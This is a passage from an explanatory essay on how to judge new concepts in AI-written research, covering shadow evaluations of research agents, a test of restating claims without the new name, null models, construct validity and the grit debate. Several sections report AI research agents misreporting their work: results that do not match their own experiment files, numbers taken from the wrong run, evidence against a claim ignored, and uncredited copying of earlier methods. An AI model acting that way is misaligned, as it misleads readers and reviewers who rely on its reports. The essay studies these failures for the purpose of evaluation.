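The study is limited to one topic, and only two people rated the theories. The link between complexity and ratings comes only from the scores of GPT-5.5, which had also written some of the theories. Only 17 of the 73 human participants had published on racial or gender inequality, and these experts did better than the other participants on the hardest task, pairs for gender (0.118 against −0.042).

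The benchmark is also correlational, so a theory could be right about the causes and still score badly. Some of the features are crude. To estimate the share of Black authors, the researchers guessed each author's country of birth from their surname and then used that country's racial makeup. A Black American with a common English surname would presumably count as mostly white. Participants who theorized about Black authors were therefore predicting this estimate rather than the actual share.

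### Five hand-picked personality traits

Automated researchers have struggled more with whole research projects than with theories alone. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and had each paper's authors grade the result, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in a general-purpose framework called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for its own model use and a separate budget for experiments.

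The agent handled all of the research engineering, but the graders rejected both papers. On a conference scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other scored 1.

The paper that scored 2 is especially relevant because its question was about concepts. A language model's persona is a stable pattern in how it behaves. The human researchers had asked whether personas break down into separate traits that people can measure and control by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent picked five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It trained models toward each trait and treated the resulting change in the weights as that trait's direction.

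The agent measured how strongly a model showed a trait mainly by the fraction of the model's words that appeared on a list for that trait. The reviewer, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, called this "a weak and potentially circular measure". If the training texts for "cautious" often contain "perhaps" and "however", and the word list includes them too, training will raise the score by teaching the model to use those words. The model may still give incautious advice, such as telling someone to put all their savings into one stock.

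Africa also wrote that the traits "appear hand-picked" and that the results did not hold when the agent went from five traits to ten. He suggested starting from an established set, such as the five broad personality traits that psychologists use, or from an earlier paper. He also could not see what the new trait space was for. An existing method controls personas by adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs. In the agent's own test, changing the weights worked no better than that method when both had the same capacity.

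The agent had already received much of this criticism. It could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer pointed out that the traits were hand-picked, asked how a fixed word list could measure verbosity, and never recommended acceptance. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agent responded to such objections by narrowing its claims and adding caveats instead of changing the design. The resulting paper was honest but very hard to read. Judges therefore have good reason to read the limitations of a machine-written paper first, since a fatal flaw may be listed among a dozen minor ones.

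The other paper was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent also proposed a detector that used only the model's outputs. The paper described it in two incompatible ways, and Nguyen wrote that it was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another.

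### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had already answered the same questions in their own way, and could have marked the agent down for taking a different approach. Africa's review shows some sign of this in a side comment that the agent "basically misses the point of our paper". But his complaint about the word lists does not depend on which approach one prefers.

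Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems but reply that the papers were unambiguously poor. They have published the reviews so that other experts can disagree. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed the test and interpreted the results.

The agent left more than half of its model budget unspent on both questions, so a shortage of money does not explain the results. Its framework or a lack of time might have held it back. To check the framework, the team repeated the question about tabular data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own framework. Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes, although it found a more realistic dataset. The experiment also required the agent to submit a paper, so it could not report that it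 had failed, which a human researcher might have done.

### Larger samples and newer models

A larger study found similar results in computer science. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 papers in 13 areas, and judged that none was good enough for a top conference. About half the papers had experiments too small to support much of a conclusion. The human reviewers checked whether the papers were honest, not whether the ideas were new, so we learn more from the study about the evidence behind the agents' named methods than about the concepts themselves.

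Frequent acronyms in an agent's titles were not a reliable sign of inaccurate papers. Kimi Code, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, began 51% of its titles with an acronym, as in "CAGER: Causal Geometric Explanation Recovery", and OpenAI's Codex began 49% of its titles with one. But the reported results or methods did not match the experiment files in 77% of Kimi Code's papers, compared with only 5% of Codex's. A judge would learn much more from the files than from the title. The agents' instructions included a warning that an apparently new idea may already exist "under a different name".

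Finding a reported number in an agent's files does not show that the agent reported it correctly. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes numbers that an agent made up from numbers that it produced but reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. A quick search of the logs would catch only the made-up ones. The same paper cites work by Eulig suggesting that research agents may defend mechanisms that their own data contradict. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists a related failure, in which an agent mentions the evidence against its claim and then ignores it in the conclusions.

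The models in these studies are already out of date, but the problem persists with newer ones. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, tested nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 15 papers each. None of the 135 submissions passed all the requirements, but 128 of them lacked some required file or record, such as a timestamped plan, and a submission without one could still contain good science. GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with 6 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

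The figures on explanation are more worrying. Of the 135 submissions, 83 missed the scientific targets and 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation. Since 52 reached the targets but only 31 had adequate analysis or explanation, at least 21 must have reached the targets without adequately analyzing or explaining their results.

Automated researchers have done much better when the goal is to improve a score on a fixed metric that a program can check. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents beat human experts at optimizing language models on the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In tasks like these, a reader can check the agent's write-up against the score. A paper that proposes a new trait or mechanism usually has no such score, so the reader first has to work out what the author measured.

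## Restating the claim without the new name

The quickest way to find out what an author measured is to replace the new name with its definition and read the claims again. McDermott's trick of renaming UNDERSTAND as G0034 removes the suggestive word but puts nothing in its place. With the definition there instead, a reader can see what the evidence is about. The test has five steps:

1. Find the definition that fixes the concept, in the methods section or, better, in the code.
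2. Replace the name with that definition in the title, the abstract and the other central claims.
3. Mark each sentence that no longer follows from the evidence.
4. Check whether the definition already includes the result that the author wants the concept to explain.
5. Search for the same idea under older names.

The sentences that fail step 3 depend on surplus meaning, which is what readers infer from a name beyond what its definition or measurement supports.

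### A constructed example: "value stability"

In this invented case, an automated researcher writes 100 moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to lie to spare a friend's feelings, and rewords each one in ten ways. It defines a model's "value stability" as the share of the 1,000 reworded questions that the model answers the same way as the original question. Model A scores 94% and model B scores 71%. The researcher then makes five claims in its paper.

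| Claim in the paper | The claim with the definition put in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model A has more stable values than model B | Model A gave the same answer to 94% of the paraphrases, and model B to 71% | Survives |
| Model A's values depend little on wording | Model A's answers vary little with wording | Survives, at least for these questions |
| Model A answers consistently because its values are stable | Model A gives the same answer to most paraphrases because it gives the same answer to most paraphrases | Circular |
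| Models with stable values give in less often when a user objects | Models that give the same answer to more paraphrases give in less often when a user objects | Survives if the paper also measured how often models gave in |
| Model A will keep its goals under pressure | A model that gives the same answer to 94% of the paraphrases will keep its goals under pressure | Does not follow |

The last claim might be true, but the paper has no evidence for it. None of the prompts put the model under pressure, and an answer to a question about lying is not a goal. A model could answer every paraphrase the same way and still abandon a task as soon as a user gave it a reason to. The claim sounds reasonable only because people with stable values tend to stick to their goals.

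The fourth claim is more interesting when restated. "Models with stable values give in less often" sounds too obvious to need checking. It is much less obvious that we can learn anything about how a model handles an argument from its answers to paraphrases, so if the data support this, the author has learned something.

The code matters because it can differ from the written definition. If this paper's code counts two refusals as the same answer, a model that always refuses to discuss ethics would have perfect value stability, and readers wouldn't learn that from the abstract. Zhang and colleagues found that one agent's papers usually failed to match its own experiment files, which is another reason to check the code.

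Step 3 can be unfair to an author who offers the metric as an indicator of something broader. Other evidence in the paper may still support a sentence that does not follow from the definition. For example, an experiment might show that high-scoring models kept working on an assigned goal while users tried to talk them out of it. The judge should look for such evidence before marking the sentence.

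### Measures that contain the outcome

The circular claim in the table is easy to spot because the whole definition appears on both sides of "because". Circularity is harder to spot when the outcome is only one part of the measure.

Suppose the author changes the definition of value stability to *S* = (*A* + *B*) / 2, where *A* is the share of paraphrases that get the same answer and *B* is how often the model holds its position when a user objects. The author then reports that value stability predicts how often models hold their position. Even if *A* and *B* are uncorrelated and vary equally across models, the correlation between *S* and *B* will be 1/√2, or about 0.71, entirely because *B* is part of *S*. The judge should ask for the correlation between *A* and *B*, which here is zero.

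The overlap may not appear in the formula. In the persona paper that David Africa reviewed, the worry was that the training texts and the word lists used to score them had words in common.

### Several theories for the same numbers

A real case comes from finance, where researchers look for "signals", which are facts about companies that predict which stocks will do better than others. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, generated 31,460 candidate signals by combining items from company accounts, and kept the 96 that passed a series of statistical tests, including a comparison with more than 200 known predictors. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo then named each signal, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three complete papers about each one, with a different theoretical justification each time, for a total of 288 papers.

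The experiment was partly a warning about "HARKing" (hypothesizing after the results are known), and the fictional author of all the papers is I. M. Harking.

A bad name could easily influence the theory because each signal was named before it was explained. The prompt for naming a signal contained the accounting items, the form of the calculation, and an instruction to provide a "descriptive and short name". The prompt for the introduction contained the invented name and an instruction to propose economic mechanisms that would link the signal to stock returns.

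GPT-3.5-turbo named one of the signals "Inventory Efficiency Ratio". Its formula is

(*CSTK*ₜ − *CSTK*ₜ₋₁) / *COGS*ₜ₋₁

where *CSTK* is the common stock on the company's balance sheet, *COGS* is its cost of goods sold, and *t* is the year. Inventory does not appear in it. (Accountants do divide the cost of goods sold by inventory to see how quickly a company sells its goods, which may be where the name came from.) After step 2, the claim is that growth in common stock, relative to last year's cost of goods sold, predicts returns. A theory about how well managers run their warehouses gets no support from that.

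Of the 95 names that Novy-Marx and Velikov list, 37 belong to signals with the same numerator, the change in common stock. Here are five of them:

| Invented name | What the change in common stock is divided by |
|---|---|
| Inventory Efficiency Ratio | Cost of goods sold |
| Inventory Adjusted Cash Flow | Receivables (money that customers owe) |
| Revenue Efficiency Factor | Selling, general and administrative expenses |
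| Net Asset Utilization Gap | Property, plant and equipment |
| Employees per Share Sensitivity | Number of employees |

A company's common stock grows mainly when it issues new shares. One of the other names, "Equity Dilution Factor", nearly describes this, since new shares dilute existing owners' stakes.

Step 5 turns up an older name, because finance researchers have studied share issuance for decades. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, searched about 29,000 accounting ratios and placed growth in common stock under the established theme of external financing. They divided this growth by each of 65 accounting items. In data from 1963 to 1980, companies with more growth in common stock went on to have lower returns on average, whichever item was the denominator. So the numerator probably accounts for most of the predictive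 power, and many of the 37 names may describe variations on one old finding. The variations could still add some predictive power of their own, since each signal had to predict returns even after Novy-Marx and Velikov controlled for closely related predictors.

The competing theories are a separate problem. In a later version of the project, Novy-Marx and Velikov had a model write four papers on each of 95 signals. The theory in one paper is that investors react slowly to information. Another paper's theory is based on companies' production decisions, and a third's on investors' consumption. For the fourth, the model could choose any theory. All four papers on a signal explain the same results.

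Bayes' rule shows how little those results do to separate the theories. If *E* is the evidence and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are two of the theories, then

P(*T*₁ | *E*) / P(*T*₂ | *E*) = [P(*T*₁) / P(*T*₂)] × [P(*E* | *T*₁) / P(*E* | *T*₂)]

The last fraction compares how strongly each theory led us to expect the evidence. Because the model wrote every theory to fit the results, that fraction is close to one, and a reader who thought the two theories equally likely beforehand should still think so. The results may be good evidence that the signal is more than noise, but if they fit every theory equally well, they don't favor any of them. If only one of four theories can be right and nothing else separates them, none should get more than a 25% chance, however well its paper is written.

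Novy-Marx and Velikov think it is sometimes acceptable to hypothesize after seeing the results. According to legend, Newton thought of gravity after seeing an apple fall, but his theory also accounted for the tides and the motion of the planets. Novy-Marx and Velikov recommend judging economic stories partly by what they predict beyond the finding that prompted them. If only one theory implies that a signal should work better among small companies, the data can start to separate it from the others.

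Human authors' explanations have not been much more informative about which signals last. Chen and colleagues compared about 200 published predictors with signals they found simply by searching accounting data for strong correlations. After the original study periods, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns on average, and the others kept 51%.

The published explanations may still be true. If a paper correctly says that investors are making a mistake, they may read it and stop, and the returns will shrink. The result is harder to reconcile with explanations that treat the returns as a reward for taking risk, because publishing such an explanation gives no obvious reason for the returns to fade. Yet returns on risk-based predictors shrank by about 71%, compared with 42% for the rest. There were only 36 risk-based predictors, and the difference was only marginally significant.

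### Searching for older names

A search for the new name will usually find nothing, since the author has just invented it. The judge should search for the restated definition, including what goes into the measure, what the calculation does and what the author uses it for. For value stability, that search would lead to work on how sensitive language models are to the wording of prompts. It might also lead to what psychologists call parallel-forms reliability, which is whether people score about the same on two equivalent versions of a test. Finding this older name is useful because psychologists already know that a test can be reliable in this sense and still measure the wrong thing.

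Such relabeling seems to be common in machine-written research. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-generated research proposals and papers, mostly written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They told the experts to assume the documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit.

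The source papers' authors confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 documents, or 24%. Another six documents scored 4 or 5, but Gupta and Pruthi could not confirm those scores with the source authors. Including them brings the figure to 36%.

One proposal that scored 5, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", described a "resonance graph" where the earlier paper had used a weighted adjacency matrix, a standard table of numbers showing how strongly each pair of items is connected. The rest of the method matched step by step, and the earlier paper's authors agreed that the proposal had copied it. Expert reviewers in a previous study had read the same proposal without noticing the copying. They were rating its novelty and feasibility and had not been asked to search for a source.

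Telling experts to assume plagiarism could make them too quick to find it. In four cases, the source authors lowered the experts' score by two points or more, although the 24% already includes these changes. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources.

Newer systems may copy less, but there is little evidence either way. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026), six experts rated five proposals, and two of the newer systems averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty. A simpler system that drafts a plan and then criticizes it averaged 2.17. But the study did not check for copying, and the resonance graph had also impressed people who were not looking for its source. AI judges can't replace a search either. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), they gave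 machine-written research questions high scores for novelty and preferred them to questions based on human-written papers.

Automated detectors did poorly in Gupta and Pruthi's tests, mainly because they failed to find the source. The tests used 480 papers that GPT-4o had disguised as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recognized about 89% of the copies when they were given the source. When they had to find it through an academic search engine, Claude caught 51% and GPT-4o caught 69%. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar caught none of the 36 proposals they were tested on.

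Every proposal in that test was a copy, so a detector that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, therefore also measured false alarms. They disguised each of 95 recent papers in four ways, making 380 copies, and gave each novelty check a pool of up to 20 papers that included the source. One check rejected all 380 copies, but it still rejected 359 of them when the pool no longer included the source. It also rejected 96% of a separate set of 400 ideas that human researchers later published, at least in part, so a rejection from that check is almost no evidence that an idea is old.

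Two other checks did much better. CoI-Agent caught 368 of the copies and rejected 3.8% of the later-published ideas, while Liu and colleagues' ClaimNov caught 367 and rejected 1.5%. ClaimNov breaks a proposal into separate claims and compares each with earlier work, much as a judge does by hand in step 5. But finding the source among 20 papers is far easier than finding it among everything ever published, and Gupta and Pruthi's detectors failed at finding the source.

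The checks are weaker when the relabeled concept is only one part of a paper that is otherwise new. Liu and colleagues collected 160 papers for which a human reviewer had identified an earlier paper that already made one of the contributions. ClaimNov ranked that earlier paper first only 21% of the time, while a simple search for the most similar paper did so 37% of the time, again from a pool of about 20. For now, it seems best to have software suggest candidates and someone who knows the field read the closest ones.

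A concept that turns out to have an older name may still be a good one, and people may have spent years testing it. The judge can then use the existing evidence instead of starting again, but the new paper has to show what it adds.

### False claims and early concepts

Restating a claim makes it clear what to check, but the restated claim can still be false. "Model A's answers vary little with wording" describes exactly what the researcher measured, yet the paraphrases may have differed by only a comma, or the agent may have copied the 94% from the wrong run.

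The test can also be too strict for a new concept, because a good concept may apply beyond the range of its first measure. Suppose an early user of mercury thermometers had insisted that "temperature" meant only the height of the mercury in the tube. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so any claim about colder temperatures would have failed step 3. Giving up such claims permanently would have been a mistake, since alcohol thermometers work well below that point and roughly agree with mercury ones where both can be used. People had good reason to think that both instruments measured the same quantity, and that it continued below mercury's freezing point.

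A judge should let a sentence that fails step 3 stay in the paper if the author presents it as a conjecture and says what would count against it. Some of these sentences may be the paper's most interesting ideas. For example, "Model A will keep its goals under pressure" could become a prediction that models with higher agreement scores will abandon an assigned task less often when users push them to. If that prediction is right, there will be a little more reason to call what the scores measure "value stability."

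## Comparing the concept with random substitutes and existing measures

Suppose the prediction about assigned tasks comes true, and across 40 models, those that answer reworded moral questions more consistently also abandon their tasks less often. The name "value stability" could still be wrong. Models that answer any reworded questions consistently, even questions about geography, might abandon tasks less often, in which case the result has nothing to do with values. Or more capable models might do better at both, and an existing capability score would have predicted the same thing. A judge can check the first explanation by comparing the concept with random substitutes, and the second by comparing it with existing measures.

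### How to run a null model

A null model shows how well arbitrary or random substitutes would do on the same test. For value stability, it would go like this:

1. Pick a statistic that expresses the claim, such as the correlation between a model's agreement score and how often it abandons a task.
2. Compute that statistic for the proposed concept.
3. Make many substitutes that lack whatever the name refers to but are otherwise similar, such as 1,000 sets of 100 questions about geography, cooking and so on, each question reworded in ten ways.
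4. Compute the same statistic for every substitute.
5. Count the substitutes that do at least as well as the concept.

The empirical p-value is *p* = *b* / *N*, where *N* is the number of substitutes and *b* is the number that do at least as well as the concept. If 400 of the 1,000 sets predict abandoned tasks at least as well as the moral questions, *p* is 0.4 and the author has no reason to mention values. If only three do, *p* is 0.003 and the moral content probably matters.

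### An audit of Kosmos

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) uses null models to test three radiation hypotheses from Kosmos, Edison Scientific's system. All three concern gene expression, or how active a gene is.

One hypothesis was that a cell line's DNA damage response (DDR), the machinery that detects and repairs broken DNA, predicts how strongly the line reacts to radiation through the protein p53. Nusrat and Nusrat scored "DDR competence" in four human cell lines as the mean expression before irradiation of five genes that Kosmos had specified. They measured the reaction as the average change in activity of nine genes that p53 controls, six hours after irradiation. They then drew 10,000 random sets of five genes, scored the cell lines on each set in the same way, and correlated those scores with the reaction.

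Kosmos had also proposed that two genes, OGT and CDO1, predict how strongly certain groups of genes respond to radiation in 16 breast cancer cell lines. Nusrat and Nusrat used 10,000 single genes as substitutes for this test. The last hypothesis was that a signature, the average of 12 genes, predicts how soon prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. They compared it with 5,000 random 12-gene signatures in 248 patients.

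| Claim | Result | Substitutes that did at least as well | Empirical *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR competence predicts the p53 reaction | Correlation of −0.40 | About 7,560 of 10,000 | 0.756 |
| OGT predicts the response of genes that radiation turns down | Correlation of 0.23 | About 3,410 of 10,000 | 0.341 |
| CDO1 predicts the response of genes that radiation turns up | Correlation of 0.70 | 39 of 10,000 | 0.0039 |
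| The signature ranks patients by risk | Concordance of 0.613 | 83 of 5,000 | 0.0166 |
| The signature has a large effect on risk | Log hazard ratio of 0.899 | 1,869 of 5,000 | 0.3738 |

Nusrat and Nusrat ignored the sign of the correlations and the log hazard ratio, so a random gene set with a correlation of +0.6 counted as doing better than DDR competence.

"DDR competence" did no better than five genes chosen at random, but with only four cell lines, almost nothing could have. The −0.40 is a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the lines. Four lines can come in 24 orders, and 18 of those (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative. That is nearly the same as the share of random gene sets that did at least as well. Even a perfect correlation would occur by chance in 2 of the 24 orders, or 8% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. Nusrat and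 Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but it would be more accurate to say that four cell lines cannot test it and that Kosmos should not have presented it as a discovery.

The signature's two results are its concordance and its hazard ratio. Concordance is the share of pairs of patients in which the one with the higher score relapses first, so guessing gets 0.5. The hazard ratio is how many times higher the relapse rate gets when the score rises by one unit, which for this signature was 2.46 (the table gives its logarithm). An ordinary significance test on that ratio gives *p* = 0.007, but it only compares the signature with having no relation to relapse. Many random signatures are related to relapse, probably because they pick up genes linked to how fast cells divide. Nusrat and Nusrat cite an earlier paper whose title reports that most random gene signatures are significantly associated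 with breast cancer outcome.

Nusrat and Nusrat classify the signature as ambiguous because it beat the random signatures on concordance but not on the hazard ratio. It ranks patients unusually well, but its effect per unit is ordinary. Concordance is probably the fairer comparison, because the hazard ratio depends on each score's scale. If one score varies half as much between patients as another but ranks them identically, its log hazard ratio will be twice as large. Nusrat and Nusrat describe no step that puts the signatures on a common scale.

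### Choosing the substitutes

Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that drawing genes at random treats them as interchangeable when they are not. The expression of genes in the same pathway tends to rise and fall together, so five repair genes may behave differently from five random genes because they share a pathway, regardless of what that pathway does. A harder test would compare them with other sets of five genes that work together, such as genes for digesting sugar. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest substitutes that match the original genes in typical expression or in how many other genes they connect to.

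If the moral questions are longer than the geography questions, or if models refuse to answer them more often, the two sets differ in more than their subject. A null model can also be too hard to beat. If half of the supposedly random questions are about promises and loyalty, the random set measures much the same thing as the original set, and the concept will look useless even if it is useful.

### Counting the failed attempts

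CDO1 did far better than most random genes, and Nusrat and Nusrat call it a well-supported discovery. The strength of this evidence depends on how Kosmos found the gene. If Kosmos chose CDO1 for biological reasons and then checked it, a result that only 39 genes in 10,000 can match is strong evidence. But if it looked through thousands of genes and reported one of the best, we should expect a result like this by chance. Among 10,000 genes unrelated to the response or to each other, the best would typically correlate with the response at about 0.8 across 16 cell lines.

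Kosmos also drew on published work about metabolism and stress, so the correct answer may be somewhere in between. However, the *p*-value does not account for a search, and Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data that Kosmos analyzed. They acknowledge that independent data would have been better.

Even a small search can produce a worthless concept that passes by chance. If an automated researcher tries *k* unrelated and worthless concepts, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95*ᵏ*. For 20 concepts, that is 64%. So a judge needs the full log of what the system tried. With it, the judge can include the whole search in the null model by repeatedly shuffling the outcomes among the cases, rerunning the search, and recording the best result. The reported concept should beat most of these best results. Without the log, the judge needs new data to test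 the concept.

### Evidence that the name fits

A score can beat every random substitute and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Psychologists have worked on this problem since 1955, when Cronbach and Meehl asked in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* how to show that a test measures a trait nobody can observe directly.

In one example, researchers tell students that they have failed an exam and measure how much their palms sweat. Scores on another test correlate 0.50 with the sweating. If the researchers only want to predict sweaty palms, that number is all they need. But if they say the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students also hate failing.

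More evidence can help show whether the scores reflect anxiety or ambition. In Cronbach and Meehl's hypothetical example, the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety disorders score highest of four diagnosed groups. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition a poor explanation. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

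Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations a "nomological network". The idea is close to Hempel's view that concepts get their explanatory power from laws. Cronbach and Meehl accept that a new construct's meaning is loose at first because it has few connections, but they do not accept a well-written story in place of results: "Rationalization is not construct validation." A failed prediction can be hard to interpret because, as Dell and Rambachan point out, if the theory behind the network is weak, the fault may lie in the theory rather than the measure.

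Sometimes the evidence gives rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on practical puzzles, 36% (0.60 squared) is a tentative lower limit on the share that does reflect creativity, so that share is somewhere between 36% and 84%.

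Few people do this work. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown for this reason. AI researchers have done no better. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and slightly under half had no argument or evidence that they measured it.

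### Two traits, two methods

Trochim notes in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that Cronbach and Meehl's network came without a procedure for testing it. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied one in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in a table. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity).

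The following numbers come from one of their examples, a 1930s study in which schoolchildren rated each other and took a word-association test. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which show how consistent a measure's results are when it is repeated.

| | Courtesy, peers | Honesty, peers | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, peers | (0.82) | | | |
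| Honesty, peers | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The two measures of courtesy correlate at only 0.13, and the two measures of honesty at 0.12. Peer-rated honesty correlates more with courtesy on the word test (0.14) than with honesty on the same test. Peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.74. The children seem to have formed an overall opinion of each classmate and used it for both ratings. Campbell and Fiske also want the traits to relate to each other in the same way under every method, but checking that takes at least three traits.

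An automated researcher can easily make the same mistake by having one AI judge read a set of transcripts and rate each model for honesty, caution and kindness. If the three ratings agree, they may reflect a deeper trait, or the judge may like some transcripts more than others. To tell which, the researcher has to measure each trait in another way, for example by counting how often a model admits a planted mistake.

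Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a trait that lacked discriminant validity is "social intelligence". In a study by R. L. Thorndike, the humor part of a social intelligence test correlated 0.48 with the comprehension part of an ordinary mental ability test, but only 0.30 and 0.31 with two other parts of its own test, on remembering names and faces and on recognizing mental states. The social intelligence test seemed to measure much the same abilities as the mental ability test.

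### Correcting for unreliable measures

Measurement error can make two measures of the same concept look like measures of different concepts. Suppose an automated researcher proposes "epistemic humility", finds that it correlates 0.72 with an existing measure of how often models express doubt, and reports that the two are related but distinct. The two measures share about 52% of their variation (0.72 squared), but some of the remaining 48% is measurement error rather than a difference between the concepts.

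Treat each score as a true value plus random error. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from the true value. Random errors add variation to each score without making the scores vary together, so they shrink the correlation. If *r*ₓᵧ is the observed correlation and *r*ₓₓ and *r*ᵧᵧ are the reliabilities, the estimated correlation between the true values is

*r*ₓᵧ / √(*r*ₓₓ × *r*ᵧᵧ)

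With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.81, the corrected correlation is 0.72 / √(0.80 × 0.81), or about 0.89. The two concepts then share about 80% of their variation and may be nearly the same thing. For the schoolchildren's ratings of courtesy and honesty, the correction raises the correlation from 0.74 to 0.91. It raises the correlation between the two measures of courtesy only from 0.13 to 0.27, so the unreliable word test is not the main reason they disagree.

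The correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the same AI judge produced both scores, its quirks will push them up or down together, and the corrected figure will be too high. It can even exceed 1, the maximum for a true correlation. The estimate is also imprecise in small samples. If the 0.72 came from 50 models, the 95% range for the corrected correlation would run from about 0.69 to just over 1, even if we knew the reliabilities exactly. Because that range includes 1, the author could not rule out that the two concepts are the same.

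### What the new measure adds

Incremental validity is how much a new measure improves prediction beyond existing measures. Researchers can estimate it by fitting one model with the existing measures and another that adds the new one, then comparing their predictions on data not used to fit either model. Separate data is needed because adding a predictor almost always improves the fit to the original data, even if that predictor is pure noise.

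A new measure can predict an outcome well and still add almost nothing to an existing one. Suppose an existing capability score correlates 0.50 with finishing a task, and so accounts for 25% of the variation, while a new score correlates 0.45. Together, the two scores account for 25.7% of the variation if they correlate 0.80 with each other, but 37.8% if they correlate only 0.20.

The choice of existing measures matters as much as the statistics. A new concept looks good when compared with a weak measure, so the judge should insist on the strongest ones. For a trait of language models, those probably include overall capability, model size, answer length and refusal rate. Novy-Marx and Velikov had more than 200 published predictors to compare their stock signals with, but most traits of language models have no such list. However, Dell and Rambachan note that AI makes related concepts cheaper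 to measure too, so an author has little excuse for leaving out an obvious comparison.

Incremental validity does not prove that a concept is new. If two questionnaires measure the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.80, and the true correlation between the trait and some outcome is 0.60, then one questionnaire accounts for 28.8% of the variation in the outcome and both together account for 32%. The second helps only because averaging two noisy measurements reduces the noise. A fair comparison for a new measure is therefore a longer version of the old one.

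### Grit and conscientiousness

Human researchers have argued for years over "grit", a concept that raises all of these questions. Grit means perseverance and passion for long-term goals, and Angela Duckworth, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, became known for her research on it. Critics say that it is mostly conscientiousness, a long-established personality trait that includes self-control and working toward goals. Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that two things are different because they have different names.

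*Much ado about grit* (2017), a meta-analysis led by Marcus Credé, combined 584 results from 88 samples totaling 66,807 people. It found that grit correlated very strongly with conscientiousness. According to NPR's *MacArthur 'Genius' Angela Duckworth Responds To A New Critique Of Grit* (2016), the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.98, and Credé called grit "old wine in new bottles". Grit had a correlation of 0.18 with academic success, while SAT scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with performance in college.

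Credé also objected to how Duckworth had described one of her best-known results. A 2009 paper said that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, who scored one standard deviation above average on grit were "99% more likely" to complete summer training. The 99% increase was in the odds of finishing, not the probability. About 95% of all cadets finish, which is odds of 19 to 1. Doubling those odds to 38 to 1 raises the probability to about 97%.

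Duckworth agreed that the wording was wrong but noted that the paper's tables were correct. She also agreed that the effect is small to medium, and her own earlier figure was 0.20. But she maintained that grit is "a member of the conscientiousness family" that predicts outcomes independently. The meta-analysis gives her some support, because perseverance, one of grit's two components, predicted academic performance after the researchers controlled for conscientiousness. That could mean that perseverance is a useful, narrower trait, or that adding questions about working hard improves a short conscientiousness questionnaire. Comparing the grit questions with an equal number of extra conscientiousness questions would help distinguish these explanations. In *Grit and Conscientiousness*, Ponnock, Muenks and colleagues (2020) complain that most studies have only correlated the two traits instead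 of analyzing the individual questions together.

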